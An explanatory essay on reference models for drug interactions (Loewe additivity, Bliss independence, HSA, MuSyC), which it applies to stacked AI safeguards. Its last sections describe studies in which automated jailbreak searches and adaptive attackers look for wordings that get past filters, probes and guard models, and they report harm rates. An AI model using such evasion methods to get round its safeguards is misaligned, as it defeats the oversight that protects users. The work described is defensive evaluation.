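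Suppose a partial agent P can never remove more than 40% of harm, and 6 units of it remove 30%. A full agent F removes 60% at 15 units. (Both Hill curves have n = 1, with K = 2 for P and K = 10 for F.) The pair should remove at least 60%, but no dose of P reaches 60% alone, so P(60%) doesn't exist. One proposal is to treat the missing dose as infinite. P's share is then zero, and the prediction is 60%, the effect of F alone. *Additive Dose Response Models* attributes this proposal to Di Veroli and colleagues and adopts it for Loewe's equation.

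Sinzger, Vanhoefer and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of null models for combination drug therapy*, show that this extension is continuous at 40%, because as E approaches 40%, the dose of P needed alone grows without limit and its share shrinks to zero. Above 40%, the extended Loewe additivity makes the same prediction as HSA. The drawback is that this prediction leaves out the 30% that P can remove alone, so any improvement over F counts as synergy.

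When one agent has no effect alone at any dose, the same reasoning leaves a/A(E) = 1, so the predicted effect is that of the other agent, A, alone. HSA and Bliss give the same prediction. If 1 unit of A with an inert agent removes as much harm as 4 units of A alone, the index is 1/4. SBFTE's *Sinergism vs. additivity and potentiation* (2026), a note from Brazil's pharmacology society, reserves the word "potentiation" for cases like this, where an agent with no effect alone strengthens another.

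A tester may not be able to tell an inert agent from one given at too low a dose. When Lederer and colleagues fitted Hill curves to a screen of cancer drugs for *Additive Dose Response Models*, they had to discard nearly 40% of the records, mainly because the laboratory had used the same dose range for every drug and many drugs had little effect in that range.

The equation can also have two answers. De Mulder and Kuiper note that researchers commonly assume, often without saying so, that dose-response curves are invertible, meaning that each effect corresponds to a single dose. A curve that rises and then falls breaks this assumption. Suppose B alone removes 60% of harm at 10 units, while A alone removes 60% at 4 units, more at 8, and 60% again at 12. If 2 units of A with 5 of B remove 60%, the index is 2/4 + 5/10 = 1 using A's lower dose and 2/12 + 5/10 = 0.67 using its higher one, so the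 same result is additive or synergistic depending on which dose the tester uses. The tester can avoid this problem by analyzing only the rising part of the curve, but needs to test enough doses to see where that part ends.

### Curves of different shapes

The argument for Loewe's equation is most convincing when one agent is a stronger version of the other. If 2.5 units of B can always replace 1 unit of A without changing the effect, then B acts as diluted A, and combining them is a sham combination. Pharmacologists call this fixed ratio between equally effective doses a constant potency ratio. On a logarithmic dose axis, the two dose-response curves have the same shape and one is shifted sideways. For Hill curves, Emax and n must match, and only K may differ.

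C and D don't meet this condition, because their Hill coefficients differ. At a 20% effect, 1 unit of C is worth 5 units of D, but at 50% it is worth only 2.5. A tester who tries to use the substitution principle directly then gets two answers for 6 units of C with 10 of D:

- Ten units of D remove 20% of harm, as do 2 units of C. Converting D into C gives 6 + 2 = 8 units of C, which remove 50%.
- Six units of C remove 43%, as do 17.3 units of D. Converting C into D gives 17.3 + 10 = 27.3 units of D, which remove 65%.

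In *Additive Dose Response Models* (2018), Lederer and colleagues prove that the two conversions agree for all doses only if the potency ratio is constant. They conclude that without a constant ratio, Loewe's principle doesn't determine a single prediction. Defenders of the straight isobole can keep it by letting the exchange rate vary with the effect, but Lederer and colleagues call this circular because its only justification is the wish for a straight line.

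Sinzger and colleagues disagree that the model is ambiguous. Loewe's equation has one solution whatever the shapes of the curves, and in this case it is 57%. They say the two conflicting answers come from a different model, which Grabovsky and Tallarida proposed in 2004 and critics have wrongly attributed to Loewe. They also try to justify the straight isobole for curves of different shapes by deriving it from the effect of small changes in each dose.

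That derivation assumes that the exchange rate for small changes in dose equals the exchange rate for whole doses, but the two generally differ when the curves have different shapes. At a 50% effect, 8 units of C match 20 units of D, a rate of 2.5 units of D for each unit of C. But one further unit of C raises the effect only as much as 1.25 further units of D. Sinzger and colleagues are right that the equation always gives a single prediction where both agents can reach the effect, but the idea of substitution doesn't justify that prediction over others when the curves differ in shape, as Lederer and colleagues argue. Sinzger and colleagues note that Loewe himself was among those who doubted that his model held in such cases.

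Curves commonly differ in shape. In a screen that paired the cancer drug ibrutinib with other drugs, Lederer and colleagues found statistically significant differences between the paired drugs in both steepness and maximum effect. Their test shows that ibrutinib differed systematically from its partners, but it doesn't show how many pairs broke the condition. Two fitted curves almost never match exactly anyway, so a tester mainly needs to know whether the mismatch is large enough to change the verdict.

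### Proposed repairs

The pharmacologist Nori Geary accepts the ambiguity. *Additive Dose Response Models* describes his view that a result between the two conversions' predictions can't be classified as synergy or antagonism, so the tester should treat it as showing no interaction. For 6 units of C with 10 of D, that range is 50% to 65%.

Lederer and colleagues prefer to average the two conversions, a method they call the Explicit Mean Equation. It gives 58% here, close to Loewe's 57%, and they prove that the two results stay close when the curves differ only mildly. The average needs no trial and error, and in their benchmark it was about 280 times faster to compute. It also fitted the data better than Loewe's equation for drug pairs that other researchers had classified as non-interacting, 159 from the cancer screen and 79 from a yeast screen.

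This is only modest evidence that the average is the right standard for "no interaction", because the classifications weren't independent measurements of whether the pairs interacted. Researchers had labelled the cancer pairs by eye and the yeast pairs by comparing their isoboles with Loewe's straight ones. The average also did badly on a few cancer pairs with very different slopes, such as one with Hill coefficients of 1.2 and 9.6.

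David Hand proposed another solution in 2000, four years before Grabovsky and Tallarida's paper. Both conversions treat the agents as if they acted one after the other, so that the second starts from the effect the first has already reached. Hand's model has them act at the same time. At each level of effect, it takes the rate at which each agent alone would raise the effect per unit of dose, and weights the two rates by the agents' shares of the mixture:

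rate for the mixture = λ × rate for C + (1 − λ) × rate for D

Here λ is C's share of the total dose, 6/16 in the example. A computer starts from zero effect and raises the dose of the mixture in small steps to the full 16 units.

Sinzger and colleagues show how the Hand model arises from the two conversions. Suppose the tester splits each dose in half and alternates between the agents. The predicted effect falls from 65% to 63% if the tester starts with C, and rises from 50% to 55% if the tester starts with D. As the portions get smaller, the order matters less, and both predictions approach 60%.

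| Method | Predicted effect of 6 units of C with 10 of D |
|---|---|
| Convert D into C | 50% |
| Loewe's equation | 57% |
| Explicit Mean Equation | 58% |
| Hand model | 60% |
| Convert C into D | 65% |

A measured effect of 59% would therefore count as synergy under Loewe's equation and the Explicit Mean Equation, antagonism under the Hand model, and no interaction under Geary's rule. If the potency ratio were constant, all five predictions would be the same.

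The Hand model also includes some contribution from a partial agent. It sets the rate for P to zero once the effect passes 40%, but keeps what P contributed before then. For the earlier pair, it predicts an effect of 62%, compared with 60% for F alone. The Explicit Mean Equation predicts 63%.

Sinzger and colleagues prove that isoboles in the Hand model are either straight or bend towards the origin, so where both models apply, its predicted effect is never smaller than Loewe's. A tester who uses the Hand model will therefore find synergy less often than one who uses Loewe's. They call the Hand model the "biochemically most plausible" of those they compared, because it is the only one with all the properties they wanted. It passes the sham test, its predictions don't depend on which agent comes first, it works for partial agents, and it treats a mixture of two mixtures the same way as the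 original ingredients combined directly. Loewe's equation has the same properties, except that it doesn't cover effects beyond the partial agent's maximum.

These are good theoretical reasons to prefer the Hand model, but they don't show that real non-interacting drugs follow it. Sinzger and colleagues also calculated the models' predictions for a published screen of 583 drug combinations on 39 cancer cell lines. The predictions were highly correlated, which suggests that the models rank combinations similarly, though they can still classify results differently near the line between synergy and antagonism.

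### Same target or different targets

Many pharmacologists treat Loewe additivity and Bliss independence as rival models and use the sham combination test to choose between them. Greco and colleagues, for example, favoured Loewe in general because Bliss fails the test.

Nyhoegen and colleagues reply that Loewe and Bliss had different situations in mind. Loewe wrote in 1926 that two drugs can behave like doses of a single drug only if they have exactly the same site of action. Bliss's 1939 paper applies the independence rule to poisons with different toxic actions. It puts poisons that target the same receptors in a separate category, "similar joint action", which is essentially Loewe additivity. A sham combination belongs in that category, so it doesn't count against Bliss independence.

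A simulation by Baeder, Yu and colleagues (2016), in *Antimicrobial combinations*, supports the distinction. It modelled individual drug molecules hitting targets on bacterial cells. According to Nyhoegen and colleagues, Bliss independence predicted the simulated effect when the drugs had different targets, and Loewe additivity predicted it when they had the same target. The Bliss rule in that study differs slightly from the one in Bliss's paper, because it adds the rates at which the drugs kill bacteria, whereas Bliss multiplied the fractions that survive.

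Some laboratory researchers follow the same advice. *Optimal Effective Concentration Combinations and synergy evaluations for binary antimicrobial combinations* favours Loewe when two antimicrobial peptides attack the same bacterial structure and Bliss when they attack different ones, but it still recommends analysing results with several models.

Choosing a reference model by drug target requires knowing the targets, which are often unknown. Lederer and colleagues see an advantage in treating Loewe additivity purely as a description of dose and effect, because a finding of synergy then doesn't need revising whenever biologists learn more about a drug. Even when two drugs share a target, their dose-response curves can have different shapes, which leaves open the choice between Loewe's equation and its modified versions.

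Training a model on two batches of similar refusal examples is close to a sham combination, so Loewe additivity is the natural standard. Data filtering and refusal training look more like drugs with different targets, since only filtering removes knowledge. Bliss is therefore the better first choice for that pair under the same-target rule, although filtering may also affect how well the model learns to refuse.

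## Where the three models disagree, on paper and in drug screens

The choice between HSA, Bliss and Loewe changes the conclusion only when a measured result falls between their predictions. HSA never predicts a larger reduction than either of the other two, as long as each agent's effect rises steadily with dose and stays between 0 and 100%. Whether Bliss or Loewe predicts more depends mainly on the shape of the dose-response curves.

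### Why HSA predicts the least

Suppose one agent removes 50% of harm alone and another removes 20%. HSA predicts that the two together remove 50%. Bliss predicts 60%, because it adds 20% of the remaining 50%. The added part can't be negative, so Bliss can't predict less than HSA.

Loewe additivity predicts an effect above 50% if the second agent could also reach 50% alone at some dose. Loewe's equation divides each agent's dose by the dose that agent would need to produce the combined effect alone, and the two fractions must sum to 1. The first agent reaches 50% alone, so its fraction is already 1 at a combined effect of 50%. Adding the second agent pushes the sum above 1, so the predicted effect must be higher. If the second agent can't reach 50% at any dose, the extended version of the equation predicts 50%, the same as HSA.

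The argument fails if the effect falls at high doses. Suppose an agent removes 60% of harm at 1 unit but only 40% at 2 units. A sham combination of 1 unit with 1 unit is a dose of 2 units, so Loewe additivity predicts 40% while HSA predicts 60%.

### Steep and flat curves

If two different agents have the same dose-response curve, Loewe additivity adds their doses, as it would for a sham combination. The table shows one such pair with a steep curve (Hill coefficient of 2) and another with a flatter curve (Hill coefficient of 1). The measured effects are invented.

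| | Steep pair | Flat pair |
|---|---|---|
| Effect at dose x | x²/(1 + x²) | x/(1 + x) |
| Dose of each agent | 0.5 | 1 |
| HSA prediction | 20% | 50% |
| Bliss prediction | 36% | 75% |
| Loewe prediction | 50% | 67% |
| Measured effect | 42% | 70% |
| Verdict under Bliss | synergy | antagonism |
| Verdict under Loewe | antagonism | synergy |

On the steep curve, the first half unit removes 20% of harm and the second removes another 30 percentage points. Bliss doesn't account for the second half unit's larger effect because it uses only the effect of a half unit given alone.

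The flat curve has diminishing returns, so a second unit removes only another 17 points. Bliss doesn't account for this either, and predicts that the second agent will remove half of what is left.

Bliss and Loewe agree exactly when the curve is exponential, 1 − exp(−kx), because every extra unit then removes the same fraction of the remaining harm. For doses a and b, the surviving fractions multiply to

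exp(−ka) × exp(−kb) = exp(−k(a + b))

The left side is the Bliss prediction of the remaining harm, and the right side is the Loewe prediction. The two predictions also agree when the agents differ in potency and so have different values of k.

For two equal doses on the same curve, counting halvings of harm shows whether Loewe and Bliss agree. They agree if doubling the dose doubles the number of halvings. If the number more than doubles, Loewe predicts a larger reduction in harm, and if it less than doubles, Bliss does. The two models disagree when the curve is a straight line on the percentage scale. For example, if one dose removes 30% of the harm and a double dose removes 60%, Loewe predicts 60% for the pair and Bliss predicts 51%.

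Tang and colleagues summarise earlier comparisons with the rule of thumb that Loewe generally predicts a larger effect for very steep curves and Bliss for flatter ones. The order can also change with dose. On the steep curve above, Bliss predicts more than Loewe at 2 units of each agent (96% against 94%) but less at half a unit. Drescher and Boedeker (1995), in *Assessment of the Combined Effects of Substances*, worked out when each model predicts the larger effect for three common families of curves, and found that it depends on the family, the slope and the concentration of the mixture.

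### What steepness does to real scores

Twarog, Connelly and Shelat (2020), in *A critical evaluation of methods to interpret drug combinations*, simulated a laboratory that applies Bliss to drugs that follow Loewe additivity. They gave eight imaginary drugs Hill coefficients from 0.5 to 4, added random measurement error, and ran 1,000 screens. They used the spread of scores from drugs combined with themselves to set how far a pair had to depart from Bliss to count as interacting. Even so, nearly 40% of pairs came out as antagonistic when both coefficients were below 1, and 13–16% as synergistic when both were above 3.

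The results were much worse when the drugs used to set the cut-offs didn't represent the whole screen. With cut-offs from only the four flattest curves, more than half of the pairs with the steepest curves came out as synergistic. With cut-offs from the four steepest curves, over 90% of the pairs with the flattest curves came out as antagonistic.

Twarog and colleagues built Loewe additivity into the simulated drugs, so none of this shows that Loewe is right and Bliss wrong. If they had simulated drugs that follow Bliss, they would have found errors in Loewe. But the simulation does show that a tester can't correct for steepness with a single cut-off.

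Twarog and colleagues found the same pattern in a large cancer screen by the drug company Merck. Pairs with steeper curves got more synergistic Bliss scores, with a correlation of 0.57 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Some of that correlation could reflect real differences, since drugs with steep curves may interact differently from drugs with flat ones. But the algebra predicts a correlation in the same direction for pairs that don't interact in Loewe's sense.

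In *Optimal Effective Concentration Combinations and synergy evaluations for binary antimicrobial combinations*, a study of three antiseptics and an antibiotic, Bliss gave a higher synergy score than Loewe for all but one combination. In their work on antibiotic resistance, Nyhoegen and colleagues generally reached similar conclusions with both models, but the conclusions sometimes differed for drugs with steep curves.

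### The Merck comparison

Merck's screen covers 38 compounds. The company paired 22 of them with each other and with the remaining 16, for a total of 583 pairs, and tested each pair on 39 cancer cell lines from seven tissues. Sinzger and colleagues used this screen and found that different models' predictions were highly correlated.

*Applying synergy metrics to combination screening data* (Vlot, Aniceto and colleagues, 2019) compared synergy scores under HSA, Bliss, Loewe and a hybrid called zero interaction potency (ZIP). A score is the measured effect minus the predicted effect, so a positive score means synergy. ZIP assumes that adding one drug doesn't change the midpoint or steepness of the other drug's dose-response curve.

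The scores agreed much less than the predictions had. The correlation was highest between Bliss and HSA, at 0.86, and lowest between Loewe and ZIP, at 0.32. Predictions tend to rise and fall together because every model predicts a large effect for two strong drugs and a small effect for two weak ones. Subtracting the prediction from the measurement to get a score removes most of that shared pattern and leaves the part on which the models differ.

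HSA gave the most favourable scores on average, as expected from its low predictions. The mean score was 2.4 percentage points for HSA, 1.5 for ZIP, 0 for Bliss and −2.1 for Loewe.

The models rarely contradicted each other outright. Vlot and colleagues combined the scores for each pair across all doses and classified a pair as synergistic or antagonistic only if the 99.9% confidence interval excluded zero. Of 18,225 cases, 317 (1.7%) were synergistic under one model and antagonistic under another. This figure is low partly because the criterion is strict. A pair that is clearly synergistic under one model and uncertain under another doesn't count as a contradiction. Among the pairs that were synergistic under Bliss, 3.8% were antagonistic under Loewe. Contradictions were also more common at individual doses than in the combined scores, so a tester who measures only one strength of each agent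 is more likely to encounter one than the 1.7% suggests.

### What caused the contradictions

Large differences between the two drugs' dose-response curves explain many of the contradictions between Loewe and the other models. In one cell line, lapatinib with bortezomib ranked among the most synergistic pairs in the screen under HSA, Bliss and ZIP, but in the bottom 6% under Loewe. At doses where the two curves had similar slopes, Loewe's scores nearly matched those of most other models.

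Some Loewe scores were too extreme to be credible. Two pairs containing the drug SN-38 had summed scores of about −6,000 and −4,000. One partner drug had no effect at any dose, and the other had an effect only at the highest dose. The combinations mostly did at least as well as either drug alone. With an inert partner, Loewe additivity should predict the effect of the active drug, so the score should have been near zero or positive. Vlot and colleagues suspect that the software failed because the laboratory had tested the drugs at very different concentrations. These scores are therefore evidence against this way of calculating Loewe additivity, not against the principle.

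Drugs that increased cell growth caused another kind of contradiction. Dasatinib increased growth in one cell line, and its combination with PD325901 was synergistic under Bliss but antagonistic under HSA. Vlot and colleagues call the Bliss score "inexplicably high", but the formula can explain it. When one agent alone makes the outcome worse, Bliss predicts a smaller benefit from the combination than HSA does, so a result between the two predictions counts as synergy under Bliss and antagonism under HSA.

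They also describe a pair, L-778123 with MK-2206, that was synergistic under HSA and Loewe but antagonistic under Bliss and ZIP, and they couldn't trace the contradiction to the models' known limitations. The models can disagree this way even when nothing has gone wrong with them. The flat pair in the table above has the same pattern, with a measured effect above the HSA and Loewe predictions and below the Bliss one.

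Repeating an experiment can change a score as much as switching models can. Merck had tested 315 cases in more than one batch, and the correlations between batches for cell survival were above 0.9. Between one pair of batches, the correlation was 0.95 for HSA scores and 0.93 for Bliss scores, but only 0.19 for Loewe scores. A few extreme values probably explain much of the low Loewe correlation, because the correlation of the Loewe ranks was 0.69. Vlot and colleagues suggest that Loewe and ZIP scores are less stable because they need accurately fitted curves. The software couldn't calculate those scores for about 16% of the original data.

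The same models may not agree in other data. Vlot and colleagues cite a study by Gilvary and colleagues of 3,647 drug pairs from a different cancer screen. In that study, the correlation between Bliss and HSA was only 0.34, and the two most closely correlated models were HSA and Loewe, at 0.66. The two groups used different drugs and rules for discarding poor data, and either difference could explain why their results differ.

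### The proposal to use Bliss and Loewe jointly

The Saariselkä agreement of 1992 recommended that researchers name their reference model but didn't cover what to do when models disagree. Tang and colleagues proposed resolving such conflicts with five categories, defined using Bliss, Loewe and the effects of the single agents.

| Measured effect of the pair | Category |
|---|---|
| Below both single agents | Strong antagonism |
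| Between the two single agents | Weak antagonism |
| Above the better agent but below both Bliss and Loewe | Non-interaction |
| Between Bliss and Loewe | Weak synergy |
| Above both Bliss and Loewe | Strong synergy |

The 42% and the 70% in the earlier examples both count as weak synergy under this scheme. Its main advantage is that a researcher can no longer claim strong synergy by choosing whichever model predicts the smaller effect. It also treats non-interaction as a range, because no noisy measurement would hit a single point exactly.

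However, the scheme can classify a sham combination, in which an agent is combined with itself, as synergistic. Two half units of the steep agent remove 50% of harm, which is exactly the Loewe prediction and above the Bliss prediction of 36%. A measurement of 49% would therefore count as weak synergy and one of 51% as strong synergy.

The middle category can also hide interference. In the flat pair, a measured effect of 55% counts as non-interaction even though it falls short of both Loewe (67%) and Bliss (75%). Tang and colleagues argue that it would be odd to call the pair antagonistic, since it still does better than either drug alone. That is reasonable when searching for useful drug pairs, but less helpful for a developer who wants to know whether filtering has partly undermined refusal training.

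Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme doesn't yet solve the practical problem of analysing data from many doses, because a pair of drugs can fall into different categories at different doses. They also leave the statistical tests for later work.

### MuSyC and the separation of potency from efficacy

In *MuSyC is a consensus framework that unifies multi-drug synergy metrics* (2021), Wooten, Meyer and colleagues object to calculating several scores side by side because it gives researchers no basis for choosing when the scores conflict. They argue that the older models combine gains in potency and efficacy in one number. A drug's *potency* is how little of it is needed to produce an effect, and its *efficacy* is the largest effect it can have at any dose. One drug might make another work at a tenth of the dose without raising the maximum effect, or raise the maximum without changing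 the dose required.

MuSyC (Multi-dimensional Synergy of Combinations) measures these separately. It divides cells into four groups: unaffected cells, cells that only the first drug has affected, cells that only the second has affected, and cells that both have affected. Cells move between groups at rates that depend on the doses, and the model calculates the size of each group once the movements balance. It then fits three main numbers to a whole grid of doses:

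- β is the gain in maximum effect over the better drug, as a proportion of that drug's own maximum effect.
- α₁₂ is the factor by which the first drug changes the potency of the second.
- α₂₁ is the factor by which the second drug changes the potency of the first.

For the flat pair, MuSyC can reproduce both the Bliss and Loewe predictions. At 1 unit of each drug, the unaffected cells, the cells affected only by the first drug and the cells affected only by the second form three groups of equal size. If neither drug changes the other's potency (both α values are 1), the cells affected by both drugs form a fourth group of the same size. One cell in four is then unaffected, so the reduction is 75%, the Bliss prediction. If no cell responds to both drugs (both α values are 0), there are only three groups, so the reduction is 67%, the Loewe prediction.

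Separate α values can show effects that a single score hides. In one strain of malaria, Wooten and colleagues found that mefloquine made halofantrine more potent, while halofantrine made mefloquine less potent. Under a Bliss score, such a pair must be classed as either synergistic or antagonistic, and neither word describes it well.

Wooten and colleagues also claim that Bliss is biased towards antagonism for drugs with moderate maximum effects. If two drugs can each remove at most 50%, Bliss predicts that high doses of both will remove 75%, a gain of 25 points over one drug. For two drugs that can each remove 90%, it predicts a gain of only 9 points. In the Merck data, Bliss scores leaned towards antagonism for moderately effective drugs, though less than MuSyC predicted. Whether this is a bias depends on what the percentages mean. If each drug kills a random half of the cells, 75% is the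 right prediction. Wooten and colleagues reply that laboratory measurements often aren't counts of affected cells, because a drug may slow the growth of every cell by half. Harm rates are based on counts of separate attempts, so this criticism has less force for AI safeguards.

They criticise Loewe for overestimating synergy for flat curves, with Hill coefficients below 1, and antagonism for steep ones, and they reported this pattern in the Merck data. But Twarog and colleagues applied the combination index to the same screen and found that results for flat curves leaned towards antagonism instead. The two groups fitted the curves and selected the data differently, so the direction of any bias may depend on the analysis as well as on the model.

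Wooten and colleagues blame the supposed bias on the sham test. They argue that the test is misleading because two copies of one drug can jointly block a molecule with several binding sites, while two different drugs usually can't. MuSyC itself passes the test only when the Hill coefficient is 1. For the steep pair, MuSyC with both α values set to 0 predicts a 33% reduction, but two half units of the same drug remove 50%. Sinzger and colleagues, by contrast, treat passing the test as a basic requirement for any reference model. The binding argument is a good reason not to apply Loewe to drugs that work differently, but it doesn't explain why a general framework should misjudge two agents that work the same way.

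MuSyC doesn't remove the need to choose a reference model, although Wooten and colleagues say it does. Its neutral values already include that choice. For drugs that can each remove all harm, "no change in potency" is the Bliss assumption, and a Loewe-additive combination appears extremely antagonistic. For maximum effects, "no gain" means the combination does no better than the better drug, which is the HSA standard. Wooten and colleagues' claim that no combination can satisfy both Bliss and Loewe is true only for MuSyC's Hill-type curves, since exponential curves satisfy both.

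The models still disagree on a standard set of simulated data that *Non-parametric synergy modeling of chemical compounds with Gaussian processes* analyzes with MuSyC. The data have mild synergy under Loewe, much of which looks like mild antagonism under Bliss. MuSyC indicated antagonism at 15 dose pairs and synergy at 10.

MuSyC needs a grid of doses and curves that rise steadily in an S shape. *SynergyFinder 3.0*, which describes a widely available program for analysing drug combinations, presents MuSyC as a further analysis for pairs already identified using the standard models, not as a replacement for those models.

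## Experiments on filters and refusal at run time

Researchers have only recently begun to measure combinations of AI safeguards. Luo and Han (2026) describe *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* as the first systematic study of defense combinations that they know of. Two other papers from 2026 publish enough figures to compare run-time safeguards with HSA and Bliss. Neither paper uses these reference models by name, so the predictions below are new calculations from the published figures unless credited to a paper. Loewe additivity can't be tested because neither study varied the strength of every safeguard.

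### A filter in front of a small model

Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI, returns probabilities for a set of possible answers instead of writing text. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) used it as a run-time filter for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight language model. Jev scored each prompt for harmfulness, and the filter blocked any that scored 0.5 or more.

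The tests used 720 harmful prompts: 520 from AdvBench, a standard set for research on attacks, and 200 from the unsafe part of XSTest, which pairs unsafe prompts with safe ones that look similar.

| | AdvBench | XSTest (unsafe) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 520 | 200 | 720 |
| Answered by the model alone | 349 | 178 | 527 |
| Let through by the filter | 3 | 19 | 22 |
| Answered with both | 2 | 15 | 17 |

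An interaction test also needs results for a model that never refuses, with and without the filter. The study has no such model, but the missing results can be worked out almost entirely from how Cognetti and Krishnamachari defined an answer. They counted any response as an answer unless it was empty, contained one of 14 refusal phrases or was blocked by Jev. By that definition, a model that never refused would answer all 720 prompts without the filter and 22 with it.

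HSA then predicts 22 answers, the smaller of 22 and 527, and Bliss predicts 22 × 527 / 720 = 16.1. The observed count was 17, which is synergy under HSA and very slight antagonism under Bliss, with an interaction ratio of 17 / 16.1 = 1.06.

The HSA verdict means little here. Cognetti and Krishnamachari generated and stored one response to each prompt, then worked out which responses each configuration would have delivered, so the filter could not change how the model responded. The filter missed 22 prompts, so the filter and model together could deliver at most 22 answers, and a single refusal among those prompts would have been enough for HSA synergy. The Bliss comparison is more informative because it shows whether the model refuses the prompts that the filter misses as often as it refuses other prompts. It refused 5 of the 22 (23%), compared with 27% of all 720.

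### Pooling the two prompt sets reverses the result

Applying Bliss to each prompt set separately leads to a different conclusion. It predicts 3 × 349 / 520 = 2.0 answers for AdvBench and 19 × 178 / 200 = 16.9 for XSTest, or 18.9 in total. The observed total of 17 is lower, which indicates slight synergy, with an interaction ratio of 0.90.

The two calculations differ because XSTest prompts were harder for both safeguards to stop. The filter let through 9.5% of XSTest prompts and 0.6% of AdvBench prompts, and the model answered 89% of all XSTest prompts and 67% of all AdvBench prompts. Nineteen of the 22 prompts that passed the filter came from XSTest, so the model was likely to answer a larger share of those 22 than its overall rate of 73%. This is the problem of mixed difficulty again, so the separate calculation is better, though still crude.

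Neither result is distinguishable from chance. If the model had refused the 22 prompts at the usual rate for each set, it would have answered 18.9 on average, with a typical variation of about 1.6. The observed count is 1.9 below that average. In the pooled calculation, the gap is 0.9 and the typical variation is about 2.

A more lenient filter gives the same pattern. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari's filter blocked only prompts with a score of at least 0.9, it let through 59 harmful prompts (10 from AdvBench and 49 from XSTest), and the model answered 47 of them. That is more than the 43.2 predicted by pooled Bliss, which indicates antagonism, but fewer than the 50.3 predicted by Bliss by prompt set, which indicates synergy. This result uses the same prompts and stored responses as before, so it is not independent confirmation.

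### How far to trust the Jev counts

The study counts answers to harmful prompts, whether or not the answers themselves are harmful. One author read a random sample of 40 of the unfiltered model's responses to harmful prompts and judged 34 of them (85%) harmful. If that share were the same in every arm, counting only the harmful answers would reduce all four counts by the same factor and leave the interaction ratio unchanged. But the few prompts that get past a filter are unlikely to be typical, so the share could well differ between arms.

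It's also unclear how much refusal training the model had. Qwen2.5-1.5B is the name of the pretrained model, and the instruction-tuned version is called Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Some of the 193 refusals may therefore come from patterns learned in pretraining. The experiment combines a filter with whatever refusals the model produces, so it is weaker evidence about refusal training.

Jev adds some noise. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026), a review of early research on Jev, cites one study in which 4 of 510 labels changed when the researchers repeated the same run. At that rate, about six of the 720 decisions would change, which is a lot when only 22 prompts pass. Most AdvBench scores were far from the threshold, so the real number is probably lower. Cognetti and Krishnamachari also used whichever version of Jev was the latest, which makes their experiment harder to repeat exactly.

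They appear to be independent of TypeSafe AI. Both work at the University of Southern California, and neither is among the three founders of the company named in AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*. Their paper has no statement about funding or competing interests.

### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed, whose formula for correlated failures appears earlier, built a stack of seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a 2023 chat model with weak safety training. They chose this model so that safeguards would fail often enough to show whether any two fail together.

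The experiment used 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. For each request and safeguard, an automated search looked for a wording that would get past the safeguard and still draw out a harmful answer. The search had information about which safeguard was in use. It ran three times with different random seeds, for 300 attempts per safeguard, and a separate language model judged whether each response was harmful. The whole experiment was then repeated with a second kind of attack, in which a language model reads the target's replies and rewrites its own prompt.

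| Safeguard | What it does | Harm rate, first attack | Harm rate, second attack | Benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the model finds improbable | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | Blocks unusual-looking text without using a model | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | Reads the model's activations at an early stage | 75% | 21% | 15% |
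| Middle-layer probe | Reads them at a middle stage | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds an instruction that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Runs several altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | Classifies prompts and responses with a separate 8-billion-parameter model | 3% | 19% | 26% |

Under the first attack, only the guard model made a large difference. The perturbation aggregator helped a little, and the other five had no clear effect.

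Some of these figures depend on the judge. One of the authors labelled 618 of the responses by hand, mostly ones that were difficult for the judge, and marked more of them as harmful than the judge had. Using the human labels where available raised the harm rates by up to 6 percentage points. This increase is much too small to explain the guard model's result, but it is as large as many of the differences between the other safeguards.

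### Do the safeguards fail together?

Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that researchers have confused three questions about a stack of safeguards. The first is whether the same harmful requests get past each safeguard when an attacker adapts to each in turn. The second is whether two safeguards fail on exactly the same prompt. The third, which is the one a developer needs answered, is how often an attacker succeeds against the assembled stack. An attacker may beat two safeguards on the same request but need a different wording for each, so the answer to one question does not settle the others.

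For requests, the 15 pairs that exclude the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice against the model with no safeguard, the two sets of results had an average correlation of 0.62. No pair exceeded that by more than 0.03, which is well within the variation between runs, so the pairs' correlations are not strong evidence of shared weaknesses.

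Most of the correlation came from differences in how hard the requests were. After Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171. So the safeguards did not fail independently, but the experiment provides no evidence that any particular two share a specific weakness.

Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every safeguard the same 800 attack prompts to test whether safeguards fail on the same ones. The guard model blocked 786, but the likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none. Those two passed on the unprotected model's response to every prompt, so their results had a correlation of exactly 1. This could be mistaken for evidence that the two safeguards have identical weaknesses, so Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend always testing the unprotected model on the same prompts, which exposes such cases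 immediately.

### The assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked combinations of safeguards. With all seven in place, 2.3% of attempts succeeded, compared with 3% for the guard model alone. The difference is two attempts in 300, which is too small to show whether the safeguards interact. They therefore tested the six safeguards other than the guard model together, along with four pairs.

Alotaibi and Ahmed compared each result with what they call the intersection, which counts a request as getting through the stack only if separate attacks on each member all succeeded on it. The table adds predictions from HSA and Bliss. The HSA column is the harm rate of the strongest single member, taken from their paper.

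| Stack | Measured | Intersection | HSA | Bliss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly statistic | 72% | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 75% | 67% | 73% | 74% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal-priming prompt | 76% | 67% | 73% | 74% |
| Token-anomaly statistic and perturbation aggregator | 66% | 59% | 65% | 65% |
| All six without the guard model | 57% | 47% | 65% | 64% |

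Bliss predicts a harm rate of 64% for the six safeguards. It divides each safeguard's harm rate by the 74% baseline, multiplies the six ratios together to get 0.87, and multiplies that by 74%.

Whether the six-member stack performs better or worse than expected depends on the reference. Its measured rate (57.3% before rounding) is worse than the intersection of 47.3%, and Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that separate tests make a stack look safer than it is. But the rate is better than the HSA prediction of 64.7% and the Bliss prediction of about 64%.

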